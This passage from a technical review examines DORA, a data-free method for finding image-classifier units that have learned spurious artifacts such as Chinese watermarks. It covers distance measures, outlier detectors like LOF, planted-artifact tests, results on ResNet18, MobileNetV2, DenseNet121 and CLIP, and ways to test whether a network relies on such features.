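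The last measure uses Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors learned from how people use them in text. Bykov and colleagues compare these vectors with the same angle formula they use for activation vectors. When class names have several words, they take the largest distance between any word in one name and any word in the other, which seems crude. Three of the four measures use the same hierarchy, and two of those rank all pairs identically, so together the four provide less independent evidence than four unrelated measures would.

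To compare a network's distances with a yardstick, Bykov and colleagues use the *Mantel test*, which computes the correlation between the two sets of distances across every pair of classes. A perfect linear match gives 1 and no linear relation gives 0. The usual significance test would be wrong because the pairs aren't independent, since one badly represented ImageNet class affects 999 of them. The Mantel test instead shuffles the class names in one set many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. All the results were significant at *p* < 0.001, but with so many pairs even a weak relation can be significant, so the size of the correlation matters more.

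These are the correlations for the ImageNet networks, averaged over the four yardsticks:

| ImageNet network | Pearson | Natural, pairwise | Natural, layer-wise | Synthetic, pairwise | Synthetic, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| BEiT | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
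| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AlexNet | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| ViT | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| **Mean** | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The CIFAR-100 results follow the same pattern:

| CIFAR-100 network | Pearson | Natural, pairwise | Natural, layer-wise | Synthetic, pairwise | Synthetic, layer-wise |
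|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| VGG11 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| NASNet | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
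| **Mean** | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The synthetic distance performs clearly worse than measures that use data, although Bykov and colleagues conclude that it is "on par" with them. On ImageNet, its layer-wise form comes close to Pearson on average, at 0.40 against 0.43, but does worse in six of the eight networks. On CIFAR-100, it does worse than Pearson in all eight. The layer-wise natural version beats the layer-wise synthetic one in all 16 networks, by an average of 0.10 on ImageNet and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. The synthetic distance still contains a good deal of information about meaning.

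A correlation of 0.40 is moderate. Squaring it gives 0.16, so a linear relation would account for about a sixth of the variation in the distances. This could be enough to separate broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, but gives little reason to trust the exact distance between any two units.

The average also hides large differences between networks. The layer-wise synthetic figure is 0.53 for ViT, a vision transformer, but only 0.16 for ShuffleNetV2. Every measure does badly on ShuffleNetV2, including the natural ones, so the synthetic images can't be the whole explanation. The architecture isn't always a problem either, since a ShuffleNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100 reaches 0.47. For InceptionV3, the layer-wise figure drops from 0.49 with natural images to 0.27 with synthetic ones, which suggests that optimised images represent its classes poorly. DenseNet161 drops from 0.54 to 0.39, which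 fits with the poor results that Görgün and colleagues got from such images on its smaller relative, DenseNet121.

An inspector who had only the network would have trouble telling whether it was a ViT or a ShuffleNetV2. She could calculate the alignment for the output layer, and a low figure would be a useful warning. But she couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the images were bad, the offsets were large, or the network had learned to group classes differently from people.

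The settings may make the ResNet18 result look slightly better than it should, because Bykov and colleagues had tuned them on that network with the same four measures. The other networks are a fairer test. All used 3 images per unit and 500 steps per image.

### When disagreement with the dictionary is useful

WordNet is an imperfect standard for vision, since things can look alike without being related in meaning. *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) similarly compared ImageNet classes with WordNet and predicted a considerable gap for this reason. It calculated a separate correlation for each class, which gives a spread of values instead of a single average. Separate correlations would also help an inspector, because a moderate overall correlation might come from fair agreement on every class or from good agreement on most classes and none on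 a few.

Bykov and colleagues likewise warn against choosing a measure just because it scores well on such tests. Networks can use different strategies from people without relying on anything spurious. In ResNet18, the synthetic distance between "fountain" and "fireboat" is small, perhaps because both involve jets of water. "Steam locomotive" and "volcano" are also close, possibly because of the smoke. A measure that followed WordNet perfectly would miss these links. It would also miss harmful ones, such as the link between "broom" and "safe", two classes affected by the same watermark.

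The evidence is less formal for the unnamed units inside a network. Bykov and colleagues applied UMAP, which flattens a table of distances into a two-dimensional map while trying to keep nearby points together, to the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network. They then inspected distinctive clusters by hand. Channels that respond to neighbouring parts of the world, such as India, China and Japan, lay close together. This suggests that the distance captures meaning inside CLIP too, but the researchers picked the clusters after seeing the map and had no independent labels they could use to count misplaced channels.

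## Flagging the odd units, and tests with planted artifacts

After measuring the distance between every two units in a layer, an inspector still has to decide which units are odd. The table of distances is too long to read even for a layer of 512 units, so an *outlier detector* reduces it to one score per unit, and the inspector looks at the units with the highest scores. Bykov and colleagues expect some contaminated units to be among them, because a unit that detects watermarks should have little in common with units that detect fur or wheels.

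The idea comes from statistics, where a standard definition of an outlier is an observation so different from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. In a network, that mechanism might be a watermark in the training photographs or a rare but legitimate class, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Why a fixed distance is not enough

The simplest detector would flag every unit that has few others within a fixed distance, but it works badly when some regions of the layer are more crowded than others. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on it may have many similar units for dogs and only a few, widely spaced units for musical instruments. An odd unit just outside the cluster of dog units could then have closer neighbours than an ordinary instrument unit does.

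In *LOF* (2000), Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues illustrate the problem with 502 points on a plane. They put 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two outside both. One of the two is closer to the tight cluster than points in the loose cluster usually are to each other, so any fixed distance threshold that flags it also flags points in the loose cluster. Their *Local Outlier Factor* (LOF) instead compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are.

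### LOF step by step

The inspector first chooses a number of neighbours, *k*. For each unit *p*, the *k*-distance is the distance to its *k*-th nearest unit, and every unit at that distance or closer counts as a neighbour. The next step computes a *reachability distance* from *p* to each neighbour *o*:

reach(*p*, *o*) = max{*k*-distance(*o*), *d*(*p*, *o*)}

This is the ordinary distance, except that it can't fall below the neighbour's own *k*-distance. The local density of *p* is then

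density(*p*) = 1 / (average of reach(*p*, *o*) over the neighbours of *p*)

and the score compares this density with those of the neighbours:

LOF(*p*) = average of density(*o*) / density(*p*) over the neighbours of *p*

Suppose that four units are all 0.30 apart and a fifth unit, U, is 0.60 from each of them. With *k* = 3, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | U | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
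| Distance to the third-nearest unit | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average reachability distance | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Local density | 1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.67 | 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.33 |
| LOF | 3.33 / 1.67 = 2 | 3.33 / 3.33 = 1 |

U scores 2 because its neighbours' surroundings are twice as dense as its own. If all five units were 0.60 apart, U would be just as far from its neighbours as before, but every unit would score 1.

Real distances vary, so a unit scores about 2 rather than exactly 2 when its neighbours are roughly 0.60 away and their own neighbours are roughly 0.30 away. Breunig and colleagues prove that the score is at least the unit's smallest reachability distance divided by the largest among its neighbours, and at most the unit's largest divided by their smallest. If U's reachability distances ranged from 0.55 to 0.65 and its neighbours' from 0.25 to 0.35, its score would be between 0.55 / 0.35 ≈ 1.6 and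 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6.

Because no distance in ResNet18's 512-unit layer can exceed 0.71, a unit can score 2 or more in DORA only if at least one of its neighbours has a reachability distance of about 0.35 or less. A unit that responds to something unique would score close to 1 if all the other units in that part of the layer were also far apart, and DORA would miss it.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

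With a small *k*, a few chance distances can determine the score. When Breunig and colleagues spread points uniformly, so that none should count as an outlier, some still scored well above 1 for *k* below 10. They recommend a *k* of at least 10 and report that 10 to 20 worked well on most of their datasets.

The right value also depends on how many contaminated units there are. Suppose that ten units detect the same watermark and are very close together, while the nearest other units are about 0.60 away and have their own neighbours at 0.30. With *k* = 5, every neighbour of a watermark unit is another watermark unit, so all ten score about 1. With *k* = 20, each has nine neighbours inside the group and 11 outside. The reachability distance is now 0.60 for all 20, because even a neighbour in the group has its twentieth-nearest unit outside it. The nine inner neighbours contribute a ratio of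 1 each and the 11 outer ones a ratio of 2, so the score is

(9 × 1 + 11 × 2) / 20 = 1.55

This is lower than a lone unit's score of 2, but it may be enough to put all ten near the top of the list. The score would drop to 1.3 for a group of 15 and to about 1 for a group of 21 or more.

Breunig and colleagues found the same effect in a dataset with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The ten points in the smallest group were strong outliers for *k* between 10 and 35, while the group of 35 began to stand out only at 45. Because scores can rise and fall several times as *k* grows, Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF for a range of values and ranking each point by its highest score. Bykov and colleagues used a single value when they searched ResNet18: 20, the default in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The library's user guide, *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, says that the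 information needed to choose *k* properly is generally not available.

### Other detectors

LOF is one of many detectors, which differ in what counts as odd. An *isolation forest* builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the points at a random cut-off value on a randomly chosen coordinate. A point far from the rest usually ends up alone after a few splits, so the forest gives high scores to points that need few splits on average across the trees.

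A *one-class SVM* draws a boundary around most of the points and treats those outside it as abnormal. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it is better suited to learning from clean examples and then judging new ones, because outliers in the training set can distort the boundary. An inspector looking for contaminated units has no clean set to train it on.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most. As a detector, it gives high scores to points that differ from the others, especially along directions in which the others hardly vary. Angle-based detection (ABOD) uses the fact that the other points lie in roughly the same direction from a point far outside the crowd, but in all directions from a point in the middle. *Tabular Detectors*, part of the documentation for the outlier-detection library PyOD, describes ABOD's score in terms of the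 variance of the angles between these directions. Feature bagging runs a detector such as LOF on many random subsets of the coordinates and combines the scores.

LOF needs only distances, so an inspector can give it the Extreme-Activation table directly. An isolation forest or PCA needs coordinates, meaning a list of numbers for each unit. The inspector could use each unit's row of the table or the activation vectors from which she computed the distances. This choice can change the ranking, even with the same detector and network.

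### How many units to flag

A detector only ranks the units, so someone still has to decide how many to flag. The user usually sets this as a *flagging fraction*, which software calls the contamination parameter. *LocalOutlierFactor*, scikit-learn's documentation for LOF, defines the parameter as the proportion of outliers in the data. The program then places the cut-off so that it flags that proportion of the units.

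The name is misleading, because the inspector chooses the proportion of units to flag before the detector runs. For a layer of 512 units, a fraction of 0.01 gives about five flags, 0.05 gives about 26, and 0.1 gives about 51. These counts would be the same for a clean network, where every flag would be false, and for a network with 100 contaminated units. The inspector therefore can't tell from the number of flags whether a network is contaminated.

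The defaults are little help in choosing what fraction of units to flag. PyOD's *API CheatSheet* gives 0.1, which would flag a tenth of every layer for inspection. Bykov and colleagues used 0.01 for three ImageNet networks and 0.0025 for CLIP. For one of the ImageNet networks, DenseNet121, they then raised the fraction to 0.035, which lengthened the list from 10 units to 35 and added one that detects Latin text. But they could not have known from the scores in advance that 0.035 was a better choice than 0.01 or 0.1.

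Examples in software documentation can make outlier detection look easier than it is. In scikit-learn's *Comparing anomaly detection algorithms for outlier detection on toy datasets*, 15% of the points are random noise, and the detectors are given that exact figure. The page does warn that the settings were picked by hand and that choosing a model can be difficult without labelled data.

An alternative is to flag every unit whose score exceeds a fixed value. If the user doesn't supply a fraction, scikit-learn uses a LOF cutoff of 1.5. This rule can return an empty list, which is useful when the network may be clean. However, the meaning of a score of 1.5 varies between datasets. Breunig and colleagues found a highest score of 2.4 in one test on ice hockey players' statistics, while scores reached 7 in a collection of television images. In scikit-learn's own example, which contains only −1.1,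 0.2, 0.3 and 101.1, the last number scores 73. Extreme-Activation distances have an upper limit, so scores as high as 73 would be unusual. Nobody has shown that 1.5 separates contaminated units from clean ones.

The flagging fraction doesn't affect the ranking, so an inspector with time to spare can continue down the list past the cutoff. A large gap between the first few scores and the rest would be a better reason to stop than a fraction chosen in advance. To test whether contaminated units tend to rank near the top, researchers need a network in which they already know which units are contaminated.

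### Yellow stripes on cats

The first version of DORA, from 2022, included such a test. Bykov and colleagues added yellow stripes to 15% of the cat images in Animals10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of animals, and trained a ResNet18 on the altered collection. Ordinary training might have spread the response to the stripes over many units or produced almost no response, so they added terms to the training loss that forced ten units in one layer, numbers 502 to 511, to respond to the stripes.

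The planting worked, since each of the ten units separated images with stripes from images without them with an AUC between 0.99 and 1. The Extreme-Activation distance did not exist yet, so the researchers ran ten outlier detectors directly on the units' activation vectors. They measured how well each detector ranked the ten planted units above the others, averaging over ten trials.

PCA did best, with an AUC of 0.97, and LOF reached 0.93. The isolation forest got 0.51, close to chance, possibly because it picks coordinates at random. If a unit's vector has one entry for each of the 512 units, a random split uses one of the ten planted units' entries only about 2% of the time. A path through a tree has at most nine splits, so about five in six paths would never use any of those entries. PCA considers all the coordinates together, which should make it better at detecting a pattern that ten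 units share.

An AUC of 0.93 could describe quite different lists. Nine of the ten planted units might be at the very top, with the tenth ranked below 70% of the ordinary units, so the inspector would find nine by reading nine entries. Or all ten might rank just below 35 ordinary units, so she could read 35 entries and find none. For someone who plans to look at only a few units, the share of contaminated units near the top of the list matters more than the AUC.

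The flagging fraction in this test was 0.05, or about 26 units, so even a perfect ranking would have produced 16 false flags along with the ten correct ones. At a fraction of 0.01, a perfect ranking would have missed at least four of the planted units.

The larger problem is that the test's extra loss terms deliberately made ten units different from the rest, and most detectors should notice such a group. In an ordinary network, the same unit might respond to both a watermark and cardboard, because nothing in training keeps the two apart. The test shows that several detectors can find a clearly separate group of ten units among 512, which is worth knowing because isolation forest couldn't. But it gives little idea of how often accidental contamination forms such a group.

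The planted units also show that an inspector could fail to recognize a contaminated unit even after it is flagged. Three of the ten (508, 510 and 511) detected stripes in photographs almost perfectly, but their synthetic images had no visible stripes. If a detector had flagged these three, an inspector without photographs to test them on might have dismissed the units as harmless based on their synthetic images.

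### Digits among photographs

The 2023 journal version replaced the stripes with a test of the new distance. Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, together with MNIST, which has white-on-black handwritten digits in ten classes. They enlarged the digits to 64 × 64 pixels to match the photographs. The detectors had to pick out the ten digit outputs from the network's 210 using only the table of distances between outputs.

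This time there were no extra loss terms. The researchers compared five detectors and several distances, including one based on the Pearson correlation, and made the synthetic images with the same settings as in the comparison with WordNet. These are the AUC values:

| Detector | Pearson | Natural, pairwise | Natural, layer-wise | Synthetic, pairwise | Synthetic, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
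| Angle-based (ABOD) | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LOF | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| **Mean** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The pairwise synthetic distance needs no data, yet its average of 0.89 is almost as high as the best in the table, from the pairwise natural distance, and higher than Pearson's 0.80. With LOF or a one-class SVM, it ranks essentially every digit above every photograph class. Bykov and colleagues conclude that Extreme-Activation distances are generally more effective than the alternatives, but the layer-wise synthetic form, at 0.76, does worse than Pearson.

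The averages are of limited use because they describe an inspector who picks one of the five detectors at random. The choice of detector often matters more than the choice of distance. With a one-class SVM, the Pearson distance already gives perfect results, so the new distance cannot improve on it. With LOF, the Pearson distance performs close to chance and the synthetic distances do far better. A paper that reported only one of these two detectors could have concluded either that the new distance has no advantage or that it has a large one.

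Bykov and colleagues ran the detectors 100 times with different random settings. This averages out the randomness in methods such as isolation forest, but LOF gives the same answer every time for the same table. Repeating the detection doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone retrained the network or used another architecture.

### What the digit test leaves out

The digits are easy to detect in one respect, because they look nothing like photographs. The synthetic images made for the digit outputs had visibly different patterns from those made for the photograph classes, and the ten digits appear as a separate block in the distance tables. A person could probably have sorted the outputs just by looking at the synthetic images.

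They are also whole classes rather than hidden artifacts. Each digit output has a name and thousands of its own training images, and the network was supposed to learn it. The "carton" output in a network that relies on watermarks is a more realistic target. It is also harder, because it responds to both cardboard boxes and Chinese characters, and its distance to other outputs would reflect both. This test also used only the output layer, while in practice DORA searches for unnamed units inside the network, where a watermark might affect a unit only slightly.

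In another respect, the digits may be harder to detect than a single odd unit. According to scikit-learn's documentation, outlier detectors assume that outliers lie in sparse regions and so can't form a dense cluster. The ten digits are much more like one another than like photographs, which may be why LOF fails with some of the distances. As in the example with ten watermark units, the result could depend heavily on whether *k* is larger than the group. Testing a group is useful because contaminated units might well come in groups too, but one group of ten doesn't show what would happen with two units or with 40.

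A more convincing test would be to train networks in the ordinary way, without extra loss terms, on photographs with an artifact in one class. Researchers could then use photographs stamped with the artifact to identify which inner units respond to it, and check whether a detector that uses no data ranks those units highly. They could repeat this with artifacts of different strengths, and also run the detectors on clean networks to see how high the top scores usually are. AUC can't be computed for clean networks because they have no contaminated units.

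### Choosing a detector without labels

PCA was the best detector in the stripe test but was not among the five detectors in the digit test. In the digit test, LOF and the one-class SVM tied for first when using the pairwise synthetic distance, and LOF and feature bagging tied for first when using the layer-wise one. The one-class SVM's perfect scores go against scikit-learn's general advice that it doesn't find outliers very well. Isolation forest did poorly with synthetic images in both tests, which is some reason to avoid it here, but it beat LOF by a wide margin with the Pearson and pairwise natural distances.

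Researchers could compare the detectors only because they knew which units they had planted. An inspector with a downloaded network has no such labels, so she can't tell whether her network resembles the one with stripes, the one with digits, or neither. If LOF and PCA give her different lists, she has no direct way to decide which to trust. She could plant an artifact in a similar network and see which detector finds it, but this requires training data and assumes the unknown contamination behaves like the planted kind.

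Feature bagging looks like the safest choice in the digit test, though it never outperformed all the other detectors for any distance. Its AUC was at least 0.87 for every distance in the table, whereas every other detector's AUC fell to 0.72 or lower for at least one. Combining different detectors might offer similar protection. An inspector could also prioritize units that appear near the top of more than one list, at the risk of missing those that only one method detects.

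She also has to choose between the two forms of the synthetic distance, and the evidence conflicts. The layer-wise form agreed better with the meanings of ImageNet class names, but in the digit test it did worse than the pairwise form with all five detectors. Results with the natural distances were mixed, since LOF did much better with the layer-wise form (0.96 against 0.67) and the one-class SVM did much worse (0.67 against 1.00). A distance that captures broad similarities in meaning may not be the best one for finding exceptions.

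Bykov and colleagues searched the real ResNet18 using LOF with the layer-wise synthetic distance and a flagging fraction of 0.01. In the digit test, the same detector and distance had an AUC of 0.87, so on average about 26 of the 200 photograph classes ranked above a given digit. A fraction of 0.01 would have flagged only about two of the 210 outputs, so it would have missed at least seven of the ten digits even with a perfect ranking.

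## Checking flagged units in widely used image networks

An outlier detector flags unusual units, but its scores don't show what those units respond to. Bykov and colleagues searched four networks that engineers often download and reuse, then checked some of the flagged units for contamination. The search used no data, but to confirm that a unit detected watermarks, they had to add watermarks to photographs.

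The photographs don't have to come from the training set. For a general image classifier, a thousand pictures from the web would probably do.

### From a picture to a test

The inspector first looks at a flagged unit's synthetic images. If she recognises a pattern in them, such as strokes that resemble Chinese characters, she forms a hypothesis about what the unit detects. To test it, she builds a *probe set*, in which half the images contain the suspected artifact and half don't. She then runs the set through the network and computes the AUC from the unit's responses.

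Bykov and colleagues took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed two that already had watermarks. They copied the remaining 998 and wrote seven random characters at a random position on each copy. The Chinese probe set used the 20 most common Chinese characters, and the Latin set used the English alphabet. Random strings make it unlikely that a unit scores well by recognising a particular word, as some CLIP units can.

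Every watermarked photograph has a clean twin, so the two halves have the same animals, colours and backgrounds. A unit that detects dogs responds to the same dogs in both halves and should score about 0.5. The AUC is

AUC = (pairs in which the watermarked image gets the stronger response) / (998 × 998)

with ties counting as half. Most of these 996,004 pairs combine two different photographs, such as a watermarked goldfish and a clean castle. For a unit to get a high AUC, the characters must affect its response more than most differences in subject do.

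An AUC far below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the unit responds less when the characters are present. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues therefore score each unit by max(AUC, 1 − AUC), so units with AUCs of 0.05 and 0.95 count as equally sensitive. They found ImageNet classes whose outputs respond to the absence of Chinese watermarks, which a search for high AUCs alone would miss.

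A high AUC can also mislead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that small classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a network's activations often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on something that merely correlates with the concept. Similarly, a unit that separates the Chinese probe set well might respond to any thin, high-contrast strokes. Probe sets in other scripts help rule this out. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues also used Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. Averaged over 20 networks, the classes most sensitive to Chinese had clearly higher AUCs than those most sensitive to any other script, so the networks weren't just reacting to overlaid text.

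The inspector can run two more checks to see how far the problem extends. She can compute AUCs for the flagged unit's nearest neighbours, since the detector may have flagged only one member of a contaminated group. She can also, without any photographs, feed the group's synthetic images to the whole network and see which classes it predicts.

### What the searches found

In ResNet18's layer of 512 units, LOF flagged units 7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393 at a flagging fraction of 1%. Bykov and colleagues write that there were five outliers but list these six. One per cent of 512 is 5.12, so the count could depend on how the software rounds. They report six outliers for the CLIP search, where the expected count was also 5.12 (0.25% of 2,048), so six is probably right for ResNet18 too.

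Unit 154's synthetic images contained marks that looked like Chinese characters. Its AUC on the Chinese probe set was 0.94, the highest in the layer. Six nearby units (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489) were also sensitive to the characters. The researchers searched a million ImageNet training photographs for those that activated these seven units most, and some of the pictures they found had Chinese watermarks.

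ResNet18 mostly classified the group's synthetic images as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". The researchers then made synthetic images for outputs like these and saw similar characters. This fits the known link between cartons and watermarks, and suggests that the same units affect several other classes.

LOF flagged only one of the seven units, so the neighbour check found most of the group. The 2022 version of DORA also flagged unit 154. Its other two main outliers in this layer, neither of which is on the 2023 list, were unit 314, another Chinese-character detector, and unit 168, which responds to fountains and splashing water.

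Unit 154 may not be the most sensitive unit in the layer either. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues report that several ResNet18 units score above 0.95 on their two-sided measure. Watermarks may suppress some of these units, which would have put them at the bottom of a ranking by AUC.

In MobileNetV2, LOF flagged 13 of 1,280 units. Bykov and colleagues saw character-like patterns in the synthetic images for four of them (397, 484, 806 and 1131), and found with the probe set that these units and their neighbours were sensitive to Chinese characters. The count is slightly uncertain because one of their captions mentions only three flagged units in the sensitive group.

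In DenseNet121, flagging 1% of the units gave ten, including unit 768, another Chinese-character detector. Unit 427, which detects Latin text with an AUC of 0.84, was flagged only after the researchers raised the fraction to 3.5%. Three of its neighbours (463, 507 and 733) also detected Latin text.

Whether unit 427 counts as contaminated is debatable. DORA presents it as an artifact detector, but in *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues write that detecting other scripts can't be called undesirable in the same way as detecting Chinese. The classes most sensitive to Latin text include "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable clue, while those most sensitive to Chinese characters have no such connection with text. An inspector would need to know which classes use unit 427 before calling it contaminated.

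The CLIP search produced no character detectors. The strongest outlier, unit 1865, responds to white images and white backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that the other five flagged units (631, 658, 838, 1666 and 1896) were undesirable, because these units seemed to detect rare but natural things. In the appendix, they add that it is hard to explain why these five are anomalous.

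The researchers explored the map of the same layer by hand and found a group of units that respond to pornographic images. None of the units they list in that group was among LOF's six outliers, although one of them, unit 95, had been among the top 20 outliers in 2022, along with units for drugs and the Second World War. Such units might be useful in a content filter but unwanted in a children's picture search, so no outlier score can determine whether a network should have them.

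### One flag in six

| Network | Flagging fraction | Units flagged | Identified as character detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1% | 6 | 1 (unit 154) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1% | 13 | 4 (units 397, 484, 806, 1131) |
| DenseNet121 | 1% | 10 | 1 (unit 768) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.25% | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **35** | **6** |

At these strict settings, 6 of the 35 flagged units (17%) were character detectors. If MobileNetV2 had only three character detectors, the share would be 14%. The higher fraction for DenseNet121 flagged 25 more units, only one of which was a text detector.

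This is a manageable amount of work for an inspector. With three to five synthetic images per unit, the 35 units have 163 images in total, compared with 20,224 for all the units in the four layers.

The other 29 flagged units may still be contaminated. Bykov and colleagues built probe sets only for Chinese and Latin text, so they could not confirm any other kind of contamination. They didn't establish whether these units were harmful.

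We also need to know how often a random choice of units would have done as well. If the seven units in ResNet18's group were the only character detectors in the layer, six randomly chosen units would include at least one of them about 8% of the time. *Mark My Words* suggests that other units also respond, which would make the real chance higher. The MobileNetV2 result is more convincing, because thirteen randomly chosen units would contain four character detectors on average only if nearly 400 of the layer's 1,280 units detected characters.

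The yield doesn't measure how much contamination the searches missed. The six confirmed units are also repeated finds of one fault, because all three networks trained on ImageNet had learned from the same watermarked photographs.

### What survives fine-tuning

Engineers often take a network trained on ImageNet and continue training it on their own images, a step called fine-tuning. This can leave a watermark detector in place even when the new task doesn't need it. Bykov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Units 427 and 768 still detected characters afterwards, and DORA still flagged them. Unit 427's AUC on the Latin probe set fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

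In the 2022 version, the researchers examined a different Latin-text detector, unit 885, whose AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.81. They described the rise as reinforcing the Clever Hans effect and suggested that small letters on the X-rays, such as the L and R that mark left and right, might be the cause. In the 2023 version, they claim only that the effect persisted. This is safer because one unit became slightly more sensitive and another slightly less, and each figure comes from a single fine-tuned network.

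The letters could explain why training preserved the Latin detectors, but X-rays seldom contain Chinese characters. Unit 768 may have survived because few X-rays activated it, so training changed it little.

The probe set still consisted of photographs, so these results don't establish that the X-ray classifier uses text to make diagnoses. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a more direct test on CheXpert. The researchers gave each of five diagnostic labels its own symbol and stamped symbols on most of the training X-rays, usually the ones that matched their labels. They made two test sets for each label, one with the symbol on every X-ray that had the label and one with it on every X-ray that didn't. A classifier that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first and very badly on the second. An inspector could test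 a finished classifier by stamping letters on X-rays in the same way.

### Detecting a watermark is not relying on it

A network relies on a watermark if the watermark changes its answers. Unit 154's AUC shows only that ResNet18's last layer before the outputs contains information about the characters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that what a probe can read from a layer can differ greatly from what affects the answer in vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens for the objects, but those tokens had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the object tokens did influence the answer, although a probe could hardly read the count from them.

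An output unit can also be sensitive to a feature without affecting the network's decision. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues report that up to 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 class outputs are sensitive to Chinese characters. A watermark on a photograph of a goldfish might reliably raise the score for "broom" but leave it far below the score for "goldfish".

Heatmaps mark the pixels that an explanation method rates as important for a prediction. A heatmap that highlights a watermark is also weak evidence that the network relies on it. *Feature salience* (2026) compares classifiers of cats and dogs trained on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In the second, half of each class had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. The study concludes that explanations follow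 how conspicuous a feature is rather than how much it helps with the task.

Information that a network ignores can still cause errors when somebody reuses its backbone. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, examined networks that recognise blond hair in portraits of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the training set are men, so being male is a spurious clue that a person isn't blond. A network trained with GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group the network handles worst, reached 86.3% accuracy on its worst group. The researchers then kept the backbone fixed and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% of a network trained in the ordinary way. A separate probe on the backbone's features could still tell men from women with 92.5% accuracy.

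Deng and colleagues stress that neither result proves the original head used the person's sex. Either way, an engineer who reuses a backbone should be wary of a confirmed watermark detector.

### How to test for reliance

The simplest test adds the artifact to otherwise unchanged images and checks whether the predictions change. Li and colleagues did this with the carton watermark, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. That fall could have happened because characters in the middle of a picture can cover the object. But accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points, and covering a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. A second mark of the same size and contrast in another script would make a good control.

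A fault in ResNet18 may not matter equally in another network. *SwordBench* found that text watermarks did not reduce DINOv2's accuracy in a ten-class test. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that networks with similar accuracy differed substantially in which irrelevant features they relied on.

A stricter test uses images that don't contain the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make the network predict the class. Several networks classified photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them as hummingbirds, even when the photograph showed a bee, which is another ImageNet class. Using a bird feeder only as supporting evidence would be less serious, since people use context too.

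Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such features by using the training images and the head's weights to split each class score into separate contributions. A person then spent about 13 hours reviewing the ten most promising contributions for each of the 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained. That is about 3% of the 10,000 candidates, compared with 17% for DORA, but Neuhaus and colleagues required evidence that the feature affected a particular class and covered all of ImageNet.

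They also built a test from 100 of these features, with 75 real photographs per feature that show it without the class's object. The score for a class is the AUC for separating these photographs from genuine pictures of the class using the network's predicted probability for that class. A network that doesn't rely on the feature should score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, averaged 0.80 when trained only on the usual ImageNet. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes averaged 0.91, perhaps partly because that collection has separate classes for things like flags and bird feeders. The test is deliberately hard because each photograph had already misled at least two of four networks. Its scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary bird feeder causes a mistake.

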